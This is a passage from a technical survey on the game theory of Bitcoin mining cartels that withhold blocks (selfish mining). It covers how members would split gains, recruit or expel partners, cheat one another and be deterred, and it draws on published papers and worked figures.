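A group can also lower Bitcoin's difficulty without withholding blocks, by mining Bitcoin Cash, which uses the same hash function, and returning when Bitcoin has become easier to mine. If Bitcoin Cash pays as well as Bitcoin did, the group loses nothing while it is away. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco state that this always beats selfish mining, but their proof leaves out a factor of α. With the factor restored, the 40 percent group would earn 47.1 percent of Bitcoin's normal daily rewards by switching and 48.4 percent by withholding. In practice it couldn't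 switch at that scale, because Bitcoin Cash is far too small to pay normal rates to 40 percent of Bitcoin's machines.

### Absolute and relative reward

Some papers on Bitcoin's incentives prove that honest mining is stable, while others prove that it isn't. Kiayias and Stouka (2020) show in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* that much of this apparent contradiction comes from different assumptions about what miners want.

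They compare two runs of the protocol. In one, a coalition follows the rules, and in the other it does whatever it likes, while everyone else is honest in both. The protocol is a coalition-safe equilibrium if, with overwhelming probability, the coalition can't gain more than a small amount by deviating. The payoffs are "virtual" because they exist only as entries in the ledger, so the test uses what the other participants' copies of the ledger show. For Bitcoin, the results are:

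| What the coalition wants | Fixed difficulty | Adjusting difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Most coins (absolute reward) | Safe against all but one of the participants together | Not safe |
| Most coins minus costs | Same, if mining costs are low enough relative to rewards | Not safe |
| Largest share of coins (relative reward) | Not safe | Not safe |

While difficulty is fixed, withholding gives the 40 percent group fewer coins but a larger share of all coins mined. Once difficulty adjusts, the group gets more coins as well as a larger share.

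The model treats a coalition as a single actor that adds up its members' rewards, so "coalition-safe" means that the protocol is safe from coalitions, not that a coalition would hold together. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022) examines whether a series of self-interested changes by individual miners, starting from universal honesty, could lead to specific kinds of misconduct. It finds that they could not in proof-of-work systems when miners care only about rewards. But the test covers abstaining and producing conflicting blocks, and participants switch strategy one at a time, so we can infer little about cartels from this result.

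If the difficulty adjustment is what makes withholding pay, Bitcoin could change the adjustment. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose that miners report stale blocks and that the formula count them:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (2,016 + reported stale blocks) × 10 / T

Difficulty would then reflect all the work miners do, so it would not fall when a group withholds blocks. The 40 percent group would stay at 49.1 blocks a day.

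Doger and Ulukus doubt that this is enough. Under the new formula, the group would lose 15 percent of its income and the outsiders 39 percent. If mining barely covers its costs, the outsiders go out of business first. A group willing to bear the loss could still gain from withholding by driving out its competitors.

For this reason, they measure long-term success by comparing the group's revenue per unit of cost with that of the honest miners who remain. They assume that miners come and go, and prices move, until those honest miners just break even. If a group ends up with 40 percent of the hash power and half the honest miners side with it in ties, a strategy somewhat better than Eyal and Sirer's gives it 1.41 times its fair share of the blocks and leaves the outsiders with about 0.72 times theirs. Per unit of cost, the group earns 1.95 times as much as the outsiders. This figure describes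 a cartel that has already survived the upheaval, and the model doesn't include a calculation of how large a group must be at the start to reach that point.

### When other miners can leave

*Selfish Mining Attacks Exacerbated by Elastic Hash Supply* (Shibuya, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) models selfish mining when hash supply is elastic, meaning that miners switch machines on when mining becomes more profitable and off when it becomes less profitable.

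In their simplest case, the group wins every tie, and each block it finds wipes out one of the outsiders'. Set the network's original hash power, the reward for a block and the cost of running all the original machines for one block interval to 1, so that everyone breaks even before the attack. The group has hash power α and never leaves. If the outsiders still run an amount h, they earn a fraction (h − α)/h of the rewards and pay costs of h. They break even when:

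α = h(1 − h)

The right-hand side is at most 0.25. A group that starts with exactly 25 percent of the hash power drives out a third of the outsiders' hash power, reducing h from 0.75 to 0.5, before the network stabilizes. If the group starts with more than 25 percent, the equation has no solution. Each departure causes the remaining outsiders to lose a larger fraction of their blocks, and eventually they all leave.

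A group that loses every tie needs to be larger. Combining the same break-even condition with Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula gives a tipping point of about 35 percent, so the 40 percent group would in theory eventually become Bitcoin's only miner.

How quickly this could happen depends on how strongly miners react to lower income. Shibuya and colleagues compared daily hash rates with mining revenue per hash, after filtering out slow trends such as better hardware. In Bitcoin between 2017 and mid-2020, a 1 percent change in revenue per hash was associated with a change of about 0.18 percent in hash power. Once difficulty had adjusted, the 40 percent group would reduce outsiders' income by 14 percent, which at that rate would remove only about 2.5 percent of the network's hash power. The estimate covers short-term reactions, and more miners might leave when their machines wear out. However,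 every miner in the model has the same costs, while real outsiders with cheap electricity could stay after others had left. A complete collapse is therefore much less certain than a gradual rise in the cartel's share.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco think new miners could cancel the gain, because lower difficulty should attract them. This objection is weak against continuous withholding. Although the puzzle is easier, so many honest blocks go stale that an honest newcomer would earn 14 percent less per machine than before the attack. The objection is much stronger against the intermittent strategy, because every machine on the network earns 42 percent more than usual during the honest periods, which gives miners a good reason to plug in old machines.

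### Would miners damage their own asset?

Nakamoto argued in 2008 that even an attacker with most of the computing power should prefer to follow the rules, because breaking them would undermine the value of the attacker's own wealth. By the same argument, users who discovered a withholding cartel would lose confidence in bitcoin, and its price would fall. This would reduce the value of the members' income, which they earn in bitcoin. They also couldn't move their machines to another industry, because the machines can only compute one hash function.

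None of the models above tests this. Kiayias and Stouka assume a constant exchange rate between rewards and costs, and Doger and Ulukus criticise Grunspan and Pérez-Marco for assuming that the exchange rate doesn't depend on how miners behave. But it is easy to work out how large a fall would cancel the gain. Withholding pays in the long run only if the price falls by less than:

1 − α/R

For a group that loses every tie, a fall in bitcoin's price of 4.5 percent would cancel the gain at 35 percent of the hash power, compared with 17 percent at 40 percent and 31 percent at 45 percent. The risk of a price fall is therefore a strong deterrent to a cartel just above the profitability threshold and a much weaker one to a large cartel. The machines' lost value isn't a further cost to an owner who goes on mining, because it reflects the same fall in future earnings. Members also lose money on any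 bitcoins they already hold, and for a miner with large savings that loss could easily be the bigger one.

A price fall would also hurt the cartel's competitors, as Shibuya and colleagues note. If the price drops by 20 percent, the 40 percent group's 69.7 blocks a day are worth as much as 55.8 were before, slightly less than the group would have earned honestly at the old price. The outsiders' income, however, is down by 31 percent. If a tenth of their machines shut down, the group's share of the hash power rises to 42.6 percent. After difficulty adjusts again, the group's daily income is worth as much as 64.5 blocks were at the old price, and withholding is profitable again.

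The price might not fall if nobody noticed the withholding or if users didn't care. A cartel member could also profit from a fall by betting against bitcoin in the futures market. In proof-of-stake systems, where participants deposit coins instead of doing computation, the protocol can confiscate the deposit of someone who misbehaves. Karakostas and colleagues estimate how large such penalties should be when exchange rates move. Bitcoin miners post no deposit, so the penalty would have to come from a fall in bitcoin's price.

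The people who decide to withhold blocks may not own the mining machines. Some miners rent hash power by the day and have no hardware to lose. A pool operator earns fees, while the pool's members own the equipment. If bitcoin collapsed, the operator would still suffer, but most of the loss would fall on members who never agreed to the plan.

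## How members could divide the gain, and who would join or be expelled

When two 20 percent pools withhold together, they gain 8.4 percentage points of revenue, which they would probably split evenly because they are the same size. Pools of different sizes have more room to disagree about the split. In a cartel of three or more, some members might also do better by leaving together or by expelling another member.

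Game theorists describe such problems with a characteristic function, v(S), which is the total that a group S can earn by working together. For a mining cartel, v(S) is the group's long-run percentage of all mining revenue from withholding or honest mining, whichever pays more. Figures below without a source are new calculations from Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula, not published results. They assume that the group loses every tie (γ = 0), all outsiders mine honestly and difficulty has adjusted. A group with more than half the hash power earns 100% because it can reject everyone else's blocks.

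### Two unequal pools

Take one pool with 30 percent of the hash power and another with 10 percent. Neither can profit by withholding alone, so alone they earn 30 and 10. Together they earn 48.4, which leaves a surplus of 8.4 to divide. Two obvious rules give different answers:

| | Alone | Split by hash power | Equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% pool | 30 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| 10% pool | 10 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

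Eyal and Sirer assume the split by hash power. The equal split is also the Shapley value, a standard rule for paying players according to what they contribute. *Shapley Value-based Approach for Redistributing Revenue of Matchmaking of Private Transactions* (2025) gives the general formula for the payment to player j in a game with n players:

φⱼ = sum over all groups S without j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

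Here |S| is the number of players in S. The formula averages what player j adds to the group over every order in which the players could join. If the 10 percent pool joins second, it raises the total from 30 to 48.4 and so adds 18.4. If it joins first, it adds 10, so the average is 14.2.

Both splits are in the core, as is any other division that gives the large pool at least 30 and the small one at least 10. So the threat of leaving doesn't determine the split, and the pools have to bargain.

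The small pool can argue that both partners are equally necessary, because the surplus disappears if either one leaves. The large pool can reply that every machine does the same work and that it contributes three quarters of the machines.

The large pool also has a more practical argument against the equal split, which could draw miners away from it. The small pool would earn 1.42 times its fair share and the large pool only 1.14 times. If the operators pass this money on, miners will move from the large pool to the small one, and the two will pay the same rate only when each has 20 percent of the network's mining power. An operator could prevent this by keeping the surplus, which is easy in a pool that buys shares at a fixed price.

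Fake identities cause a similar problem. Suppose the 30 percent pool presents itself as three pools of 10 percent. The cartel now seems to have four equal members who can gain only if all four take part, so each gets 12.1. The large pool collects 36.3 under its three names, the same amount it would have received from the split by hash power.

*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) compares the same two rules for staking pools, whose members combine coins instead of computing power. It finds that proportional sharing can reward players for spreading their coins over several pools, while the Shapley value removes that incentive in the equilibria it studies. The Shapley value's advantage probably doesn't carry over to a withholding cartel, because a pool in the model earns a fixed reward once it reaches a certain size and nothing more for growing, whereas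 a cartel's revenue rises with each new member until it has a majority.

### Why three pools can agree and five cannot

A pool with 15 percent of the hash power earns 15 percent of the block rewards when it mines alone. Two such pools together have 30 percent of the hash power, still too little to profit from withholding, so they earn 30 percent of the rewards. Three together earn 65.2 percent. An equal split gives each pool 21.7 percent, and no pool or pair could earn more by leaving.

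The core contains many other divisions. Since no single pool or pair of pools can gain anything without the rest, every division that gives each pool at least 15 is stable, even one that gives one pool 35.2 and the other two 15 each. A stubborn member could therefore hold out for most of the surplus, because the others would have no better group to join.

More generally, a split by hash power is in the core of any cartel with less than half the hash power, as long as the outsiders stay honest. This follows from how revenue per unit of hash power changes as a cartel grows:

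| Group's hash power | Group's revenue | Revenue relative to fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (mining honestly) | 30 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 48.4 | 1.21 |
| 45% | 65.2 | 1.45 |
| Just over 50% | 100 | Almost 2 |
| 60% | 100 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 100 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00 |

When a cartel has less than half of the network's mining power, a smaller group never earns more per machine than a larger one, so members who leave can't earn more than their proportional share. A cartel with more than half already collects all the mining rewards, so each additional member leaves less for the others.

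Suppose five pools of 20 percent each make up the whole network. If all five join the cartel, they have no honest miners left to exploit, and each gets the 20 it would have earned honestly. But any three have a majority and can take all 100, or 33.3 each.

The core of this game is empty, meaning that no division is stable. A stable division would have to give every group of three at least 100 between them, leaving nothing for the other two. Since this must hold for every group of three, all five would receive nothing, which contradicts the total of 100.

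In practice, the pools would keep making each other new offers without end. Suppose pools A, B and C form a majority and split a gain of 100 equally, taking 33.3 each. The excluded pools, D and E, get nothing, so they offer C 40 to change sides and keep 30 each. A and B can then offer D 35 and keep 32.5 each, and so on. Whichever majority forms, the excluded pools can offer some of its members more to leave.

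A cartel that grows past half of the mining power also has a reason to expel members. Four of the 20 percent pools would earn 25 percent each, while three would earn 33.3 percent each. To expel the fourth, the others only have to stop building on its blocks. They would not then expel another member, because the remaining two would drop to 24.2 percent each. A member of a majority cartel is safe from expulsion only if the others would fall below half without it.

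The Shapley value still exists when the core is empty. It gives each of the five pools 20. This division is fair because the pools are identical, but three of them would leave. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory in cryptocurrencies, explains that the Shapley value is based on contributions and doesn't account for stability, which is the concern of the core.

### Instability without any withholding

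Pools can fail to agree even when all of them mine honestly. *Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues, 2015) studied how network delays affect how pools form. Members of the same pool hear about each other's blocks quickly, so a large pool wins more of the accidental forks and gets slightly more than its fair share of blocks.

No division is stable when the largest group always gets more than its fair share, meaning its share of the hash power, and no single miner has half the hash power. Because the total payout is fixed, any division pays some miner at least its fair share and the others together no more than theirs. Those others have more than half the hash power, so if they form a group without that miner, it will be the largest and earn more than its fair share. They therefore gain by leaving.

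This test may be too strict, because it lets any set of miners leave and regroup. Lewenberg and colleagues therefore also consider a milder test, in which miners can only split a pool or merge one pool with all or part of another. Even under this test, there is no stable division if communication within pools is fast enough.

The size of this effect depends on how long delays are compared with the time between blocks. In the paper's example, two miners have 55 and 45 percent of the hash power. When delays are relatively very long, the larger miner gets nearly all the rewards. But Bitcoin's blocks are ten minutes apart, and with a ten-second delay the paper's formula gives the larger miner about 55.08 percent, a gain that hardly anyone would change pools for. Lewenberg and colleagues expected the effect to grow as Bitcoin processed more transactions, which assumed that the time between blocks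 or the delays would change.

The same argument is much stronger with withholding, because a majority that rejects outsiders' blocks gains far more than it would from winning a few accidental forks. The cartel of three 15 percent pools has a stable division because the miners with the other 55 percent of the hash power mine honestly and never organise. If those miners could also form groups, they could take all of the network's revenue themselves, and no division of it would be stable.

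### Would miners keep joining?

Eyal and Sirer predicted that once a withholding group passed the profitability threshold, other miners would join to earn more, and the members would welcome them because growth raises everybody's income. The group would keep growing until it had a majority and controlled the currency.

Outside pools can gain by joining a withholding group, and its existing members can gain by admitting them. When a group with 40 percent of the hash power withholds, an outside pool with 20 percent sees its revenue fall from 20 to 17.2. If the pool joins, the group has 60 percent of the hash power and takes all the revenue. Splitting it by hash power gives the newcomer 33.3 and raises the original members' revenue from 48.4 to 66.7. Smaller pools have the same incentive. A pool with 5 percent earns 4.3 outside the group and 7.2 inside, and its joining raises the original members'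 revenue to 57.9.

It is harder to see how the group gets started. If a 20 percent pool that withholds blocks recruits a 5 percent pool, together they have 25 percent of the hash power but earn 19.5 percent of the revenue. Outsiders earn more than before, so nobody wants to join. If the group loses ties between competing blocks, members have to commit together until they have more than a third of the hash power, and even Foundry USA, with 25 to 28 percent, couldn't reach that alone. So companies would have to agree to start together before the group could recruit gradually.

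Members also become selective about whom they admit before the cartel has a majority, so its growth does not simply snowball. Suppose a group with 40 percent of the hash power can admit either an 11 percent pool or a 20 percent one. If rewards are split by hash power, the original members receive 78.4 percent of the cartel's rewards with the smaller pool and 66.7 percent with the larger. They should prefer the smaller pool, provided that 51 percent is enough. A real cartel would want some margin, because with 51 percent its branch gains, on average, only two blocks on the outsiders' branch for every hundred found by all miners, and it could stay behind for a long time.

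A small pool that joins also risks being expelled later. If the 40 percent group admits two pools of 11 percent, it can expel either of them and keep its majority. A 20 percent pool that is the only one to join is safer, because the group would fall back to 40 percent without that pool. Anyone still outside when the group reaches a majority gets nothing, though, so pools may rush to join despite the risk.

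Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras (2019), in *Oceanic Games*, approach the incentive to merge through bargaining power. In their model, a few large pools and an "ocean" of tiny miners join a coalition in random order. A pool's value is the probability that its arrival turns the coalition into a majority, which makes it a version of the Shapley value. They then divide this value by hash power:

| Hash power: pool 1, pool 2, small miners | Value per unit: pool 1 | Value per unit: pool 2 | Value per unit: small miners |
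|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 9%, 51% | 1.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 25%, 24%, 51% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

In the first case, small miners have a reason to join the dominant pool, because their machines would be worth more there. In the last case, the small miners have the stronger position, because either large pool could reach a majority by recruiting half of them. Under the March 2019 distribution of pools, larger Bitcoin pools had a higher value per unit of hash power.

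These results agree with the snowball prediction only when one pool dominates. They also leave out what a coalition with between a third and a half of the hash power could gain by withholding blocks, because in this game a coalition is worth nothing without a majority. Leonardos and colleagues caution that such values ignore ethics and operational constraints. Eyal and Sirer accept that some miners would refuse to join at any price, but guess that these miners have less than two thirds of the hash power.

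### A cartel that outsiders would rather not join

Most cartels raise prices by producing less, and firms outside the cartel get the higher price without cutting their own output. Miners could do something similar by switching off machines, which would lower the difficulty and make mining cheaper for everyone.

Meamari and Shen (2020), in *Profit from Two Bitcoin Mining Tactics*, work through an example with five pools that each have 20 percent of the hash rate. A block pays 12.5 bitcoins and costs 11.5 to find, leaving a profit of one bitcoin. One pool shuts down half its machines for a difficulty period. Blocks take 11.1 minutes, so the period lasts 15.6 days, and difficulty then falls by a tenth. The pool switches its machines back on, and all five pools mine the next 2,016 blocks at a cost of 10.35 bitcoins per block.

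Over the two periods, the pool that shuts down its machines raises its daily profit by 35 percent, while the other four raise theirs by 62 percent without changing anything. Each pool would therefore like a shutdown, but would prefer another pool to carry it out.

The tactic raises the profit of the pool that uses it only because the profit margin in the example is so thin. If finding a block cost 6.25 bitcoins instead of 11.5, by the same calculation that pool's profit would fall by 18 percent and the others' would rise by 10 percent. The others would then have to compensate it, but each could refuse and still benefit. Meamari and Shen also ask whether new miners would start mining and cancel the gain, which seems likely if machines are idle elsewhere.

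A withholding cartel doesn't have this free-rider problem with outsiders, because it harms them.

Kim and Seo (2026), in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, find a less deliberate version of the shutdown. When transaction fees make up much of the reward, the next block is worth little at first and gains value as fees accumulate, so miners may leave their machines off for a while after each block. In equilibrium, each miner turns on all its machines at a particular moment, and larger miners wait at least as long as smaller ones. In a simulation with two miners, concentrating the hash power increased the idle time and made both miners better off, which gives them a reason to merge. This matters little to Bitcoin while fees are a tiny part of the reward, but it may matter more as the fixed payment per block shrinks.

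### Paying for help instead of admitting members

A group that wants more hash power could pay outsiders for help when it needs it, rather than offer them a share of its future revenue. Qubic, for example, paid bonuses to miners during its 2025 campaign against Monero.

Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025), in *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, consider pools that normally publish their blocks but will choose the more profitable branch in a fork. A withholding group can attach a small bribe to its block for whoever builds on it. Every pool except the one that found the rival block takes the bribe, so the group gets the highest tie fraction that the sizes of the outside pools allow. Bribery therefore works better when the other miners are spread over more pools. A 40 percent group facing three pools of 20 percent gets a tie fraction of two thirds,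 and its revenue rises from 48.4 to 54.0 before the cost of the bribes. Against six pools of 10 percent, the tie fraction is five sixths and revenue rises to 55.3.

Sarenche and colleagues also propose a bribery attack that needs no hidden block. The attacker pays other pools less than a block reward to abandon a rival's newest block, and recovers the money once difficulty falls. The researchers find that a pool can use this attack against any smaller pool, and that small pools can earn more from it than from selfish mining. A group that buys help this way has no surplus to divide and no members to expel, but it has to keep paying bribes.

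In another of their attacks, the attacker pays pools to work on an easier puzzle elsewhere. This lowers Bitcoin's difficulty without producing stale blocks, as if the attacker had paid the pools to shut down. The miners who stay on Bitcoin also benefit from the lower difficulty, so here too the attacker pays for a benefit that others get free.

*Partial Selfish Mining for More Profits* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to recruit miners who don't trust the attacker. It points out that other miners may boycott a pool that grows too large, and that a stranger has no assurance that joining a secret branch will be profitable. In the proposed scheme, an attacker who finds a block publishes all but a few bytes of it. Honest miners treat the incomplete block as invalid, but a willing recruit has enough information to build on it. The attacker releases the missing bytes as soon as anybody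 finds another block.

The recruit has to know that the block exists. The attacker can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the attacker has the missing bytes without revealing them. In tests, the proof took under three seconds to produce and 19 milliseconds to check. The attacker also leaves a deposit with a program on a blockchain, which pays the deposit to the recruit if the attacker never completes the block.

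Yu and colleagues show that if the attacker loses every tie, any miner smaller than the attacker gains by accepting its offer. The attacker, however, can still lose. Suppose an attacker with 30 percent of the hash power makes the offer to one miner with 20 percent. By the paper's formulas, that miner gets 22.3 percent of the revenue if it accepts and 21.8 percent if it refuses. If it accepts, the attacker gets 27.7 percent, less than the 30 percent it would earn by mining honestly. The recruit's gain over honest mining comes entirely from the attacker's share, and the other miners lose nothing. An ordinary cartel with the same combined hash power would take nearly all the revenue, so the two miners give up a large share of it to avoid having to trust each other.

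More recruits help, but the attacker may need many of them. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power earns 1.25 percent more than by honest mining when half of all miners are willing to join. Together they would have 70 percent, enough to take every block. An advanced version of the scheme hides several blocks at a time. In simulations, it gave an attacker with 10 percent and recruits with 30 percent a gain of up to 23.6 percent when the attacker won every tie, but the attacker earned 9 percent less than by honest mining when it lost every tie.

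### What outsiders do changes what a group is worth

The characteristic function gives each group a single value, but what a minority cartel earns depends on what the other miners do. A cartel of two of the five 20 percent pools earns 48.4 if the other three mine honestly, and nothing if those three form a majority and reject its blocks. The cartel of three 15 percent pools earns 65.2 if the other 55 percent don't organise, and nothing if they do.

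Lewenberg and colleagues handle this with a partition function, which makes a group's value depend on how the other miners are grouped. In a second model, they return to a single value per group by assuming that every miner outside the group works alone. The core is again empty if there are three or more equal miners and communication inside the group is fast enough. With two miners, there is exactly one stable division, in which each gets what it would earn alone, because there are no outsiders to take revenue from.

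Deserters also have to guess how their old partners will react. Under the cautious test in Yuan (2020), *The Framework of Consensus Equilibria for Mining-Pool Games in Blockchain Ecosystems*, members break away only if they would gain whatever their former partners did, assuming other groups carried on as before. This makes it less tempting for a minority to leave, since its old partners might act together against it. The test does not deter three of the five 20 percent pools, because together they have a majority and can take everything however the other two react.

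Honest miners could also change how they choose between branches. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) proposes that miners switch to a branch that doesn't extend their current chain only if it is longer by at least a set number of blocks. If a withholding group published a branch one block longer, miners following this rule would stay on the public chain. The paper shows that withholding no longer pays under the rule if no miner has more than half the hash power. If every outsider followed it, v for the 40 percent group would drop from 48.4 to 40, leaving no surplus to divide. The rule fails against a miner with a majority, whatever number of blocks the others choose.

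## Cheating inside a cartel and how members could be held to the agreement

Two 20 percent pools that withhold together gain 8.4 percentage points of revenue, but only while both keep to the agreement. Each must tell its partner about every block it finds, hide those blocks from everyone else and keep its machines mining on the private branch. A pool can break any of these promises without openly leaving the cartel.

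Figures without a source are again calculated from Eyal and Sirer's model, assuming that the cartel loses every tie and, unless stated otherwise, that each pool keeps the reward for its own blocks.

### Four ways to cheat

| What the member does | Who gains | Who loses | What partners can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a secret block early | The member, if the cartel is one block ahead; otherwise only outsiders | Its partners | A public block, perhaps with an unfamiliar payment address |
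| Sells or leaks knowledge of the private branch | The buyer, and the member if the price is high enough | Its partners | Nothing, unless the buyer reacts |
| Mines on the public chain while claiming a cut | The member | Its partners | Less work than the member's size should produce |
| Hides its own finds from partners | The member, at most briefly | Its partners, who waste work on an old block | Apparent bad luck |

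Publishing early tempts members because it removes the risk of losing the first hidden block, which is 36 percent for a cartel with 40 percent of the hash power. When the cartel has a longer lead, publishing early only saves outsiders from wasting more work.

A pool that cheats a little is hard to catch. Once difficulty has fallen, a 20 percent pool in the cartel finds about 572 blocks per difficulty period. If it secretly publishes a tenth of those it finds at a lead of 0, it reports about 23 fewer blocks to its partner. Luck alone changes the total by about 24 (one standard deviation), so the partner can't tell cheating from bad luck. Cheating saves the pool about 8 blocks per period, worth 26 bitcoins. Eyal and Sirer note that a pool can hide a cartel from outsiders by publishing blocks from different internet and payment addresses, at negligible cost. The same method would also hide cheating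 from a partner.

**Selling the secret** to outsiders could earn a cartel pool more. If all outsiders knew about the hidden blocks and built on them, the cartel would gain nothing from withholding, and the outsiders would recover 12 blocks a day, or almost 38 bitcoins. Each cartel pool would lose only half that amount, so the outsiders could pay one pool more than its share of the gain and still profit, although each outsider would prefer the others to pay.

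A cartel member has little to gain from hiding blocks from its partner. A pool with 20 percent of the hash rate is far too small to profit from building its own private branch. It could wait a minute before telling its partner about a block, but the partner has only about a 3 percent chance of finding a competing block in that time.

### Fair-weather mining

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin isn't so broken after all* (November 2013) that a withholding coalition would fall apart. A "fair-weather" member could mine on the coalition's private branch when it was ahead and on the public chain the rest of the time. Every block this member found would end up in the main chain, so the member would always earn more than a loyal one.

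Hacking Distributed's *Response to Fairweather Mining* (2013), a reply from Eyal and Sirer's side, objected that pools pay for shares, so a member who works elsewhere half the time submits half as many shares and gets half the pay. Felten answered in the comments that this doesn't change the result, because the member can mine alone whenever it isn't working for the cartel.

Felten is right that members can gain by cheating if the cartel pays the same for every share. A cartel with 40 percent of the mining power keeps about 85 of every 100 blocks it finds, so it can pay members 0.85 of a block for each block's worth of work. A member who mines alone when the cartel's lead is 0 or during a tie keeps every block it finds. The cartel spends 51 percent of its time in those two states, so a small member who mines alone then and for the cartel otherwise averages 0.93 of a block, about 9 percent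 more than one who always mines for the cartel.

One commenter, mrkent, suggested making pay depend on when members contribute. The cartel could pay a full block for each block's worth of work done at a lead of 0 or in a tie, which would leave 0.70 of a block for each block's worth done while it is ahead. Members would then have no reason to return to the public chain, because a new public block survives only 60 percent of the time when the cartel is one block ahead and never survives when it is further ahead. But this payment scheme doesn't stop a member from using what it knows about the private branch in other ways.

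### Insightful mining

Each template that a pool sends its members contains the hash of the block to build on. If that block isn't public, the pool is probably hiding it. *Insightful Mining Equilibria* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strategy that exploits this leak, in which a rival pool has a spy with negligible hash power join the withholding pool as an ordinary member. The spy learns how many blocks the pool is hiding by counting recent templates that build on unknown blocks.

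The rival then adapts to the hidden lead:

- If the withholding pool finds the first block, the rival mines honestly until all the hidden blocks are out. In a tie, it always works against the withholding pool's branch.
- If the rival finds the first block, it hides that block and withholds from everyone else. It watches both the public chain and the other pool's secret branch, and releases all its blocks at once when either gets too close.

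The model assumes that blocks travel instantly and that honest miners split evenly in ties. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pool with the spy always earns more when the two pools are the same size. For two 20 percent pools, the formulas in the proof give it an advantage of at least 4.7 percent. In simulations of two billion steps, the pool with the spy took most of the network's revenue when each pool had more than a third of the hash power. It could also earn more than a somewhat larger withholding pool.

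They then let every pool spy on every other and choose between honest and insightful mining. Honest pools can now recognise a withheld block and never side with it in a tie. If the largest pool has at most a third of the hash power, honest mining by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. If the largest pool has a larger share, m, it withholds. The second-largest pool also withholds if its own share is at least:

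g(m) = (−m³ + 2m² + m − 1) / (2m² + 4m − 3)

This is 31.9 percent when the largest pool has 40 percent, and 29.7 percent when it has 45 percent. In these equilibria, no third pool withholds. If the two largest pools have 40 and 35 percent, they earn 45.8 and 32.3 percent of the revenue. The second pool still gets less than its fair share, but it would get only 30.1 percent by mining honestly.

Spying therefore doesn't defeat a 40 percent group in this game. If no other group withholds blocks, the group still earns 48.4 percent, because that figure is already calculated with it losing every tie.

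A stronger response is to mine on top of the hidden block. *Detective Mining* (Lee and Kim, 2019) finds that this would make withholding unprofitable for a pool. The spy knows the block's hash but not its transactions, so an outsider can mine an empty block on top of it. If the outsider succeeds and publishes, the withholding pool must release its own block or lose it. *Implement Detective Mining (Pool Software Change, No Protocol Change Required)*, fluffypony's proposal for Monero pools, cites simulations in which half the hash power mines this way. In those simulations, a withholding pool would need about 42 percent of the hash power to profit if it lost ties, or 37 percent if ties were neutral.

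### Finding the leak

Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool's manager could catch spies by showing hidden blocks to only some members, checking whether the information leaked, and expelling the culprit. If one of 1,024 members leaks everything it sees, a manager who halves the list of suspects with each test can find it in ten tests.

Each test has a drawback, because the members who don't know about the latest block keep working on an older one and may compete with the rest of the pool. In an open pool, a spy can also rejoin under a new payment address.

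The method works only if the leak causes a visible reaction. A block built on a hidden one proves that somebody leaked the hidden block, but an insightful pool usually behaves like an honest miner. It reveals its spying mainly when it is hiding a block of its own and publishes it as soon as the withholding pool secretly finds a competing one. A manager who kept seeing rival blocks appear seconds after the pool secretly found its own would have good reason to suspect a spy.

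A manager could also send suspects a template that builds on a fictitious block, so that any outsider who used it would waste work. fluffypony recommends that spies compare templates over several connections and submit a few shares to check that the pool accepts them. The share test is weak, since a manager can cheaply pay for a few shares on a fake template. Comparing connections is better, because a manager who sent the fake template to many apparently unrelated members would also waste the work of real ones.

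Researchers also monitor pools, so managers who formed a cartel of open pools would probably attract attention quickly. MIT DCI's *Pool Detective*, which started in 2019, joined Bitcoin pools with over 75 percent of the hash power and archived nearly 28 million templates. In March 2025, observers noticed several pools working on a block that the rest of the network had not received, which led to speculation about selfish mining. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025) concluded that a software bug was the likely cause.

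If a secret gets out, the two pools may also disagree about whose members leaked it. One pool could test the other by keeping some blocks secret from it, but that would break the agreement it was trying to enforce.

### When future gains can deter cheating

Partners who expect to keep working together can threaten to end the agreement if one of them cheats. Suppose a pool earns c per period by cooperating, d in the one period when it cheats, and p per period after the cartel breaks up. Let w be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of income next period. Cooperation is worth more than cheating if:

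c/(1 − w) ≥ d + wp/(1 − w)

This rearranges to:

w ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

For two 20 percent pools, measured as percentages of the network's normal daily rewards:

- **c = 24.2**, half of the cartel's revenue.
- **p = 20**, because one departure leaves the other pool below the profitability threshold. It would earn 13 by withholding alone, so it returns to honest mining.
- **d = 28.4**, what a pool earns from one period of fair-weather mining while difficulty is still low. It keeps every block it finds.

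The required discount factor is 4.2/8.4, or 0.50. For any cartel that stops being profitable when one member leaves, the condition under these assumptions simplifies to w ≥ (1 − 2α)/α. The minimum is 0.86 for a cartel with 35 percent of the hash power and 0.22 for one with 45 percent. Larger cartels are easier to sustain because their members have more to lose if the cartel collapses.

c and p come from the model and the assumption of an equal split. d also depends on a guess that the partner takes exactly one difficulty period to notice the cheating. The formula assumes that the partner never forgives the cheat and that bitcoin's price stays the same. It also overstates the loss from a break-up, because difficulty stays low for another period, in which each pool earns 25.3. Including those earnings raises the requirement for the two pools from 0.50 to about 0.64.

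Interest over two weeks is tiny, so the discount factor mostly reflects the chance that the agreement survives. A pool that sees a 70 percent chance of the agreement lasting another two weeks should cooperate if its partner would notice cheating. If the partner would never notice, even the most patient pool should cheat, because a permanent fair-weather miner would earn 25.3 after difficulty adjusted, compared with 24.2 for cooperating. Its partner would earn as little as 18.2.

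The partner could end the agreement whenever reported finds fell two standard deviations below average. But bad luck alone would trigger this about once every 44 periods, or 20 months, and a cheat could keep reported finds just above the limit.

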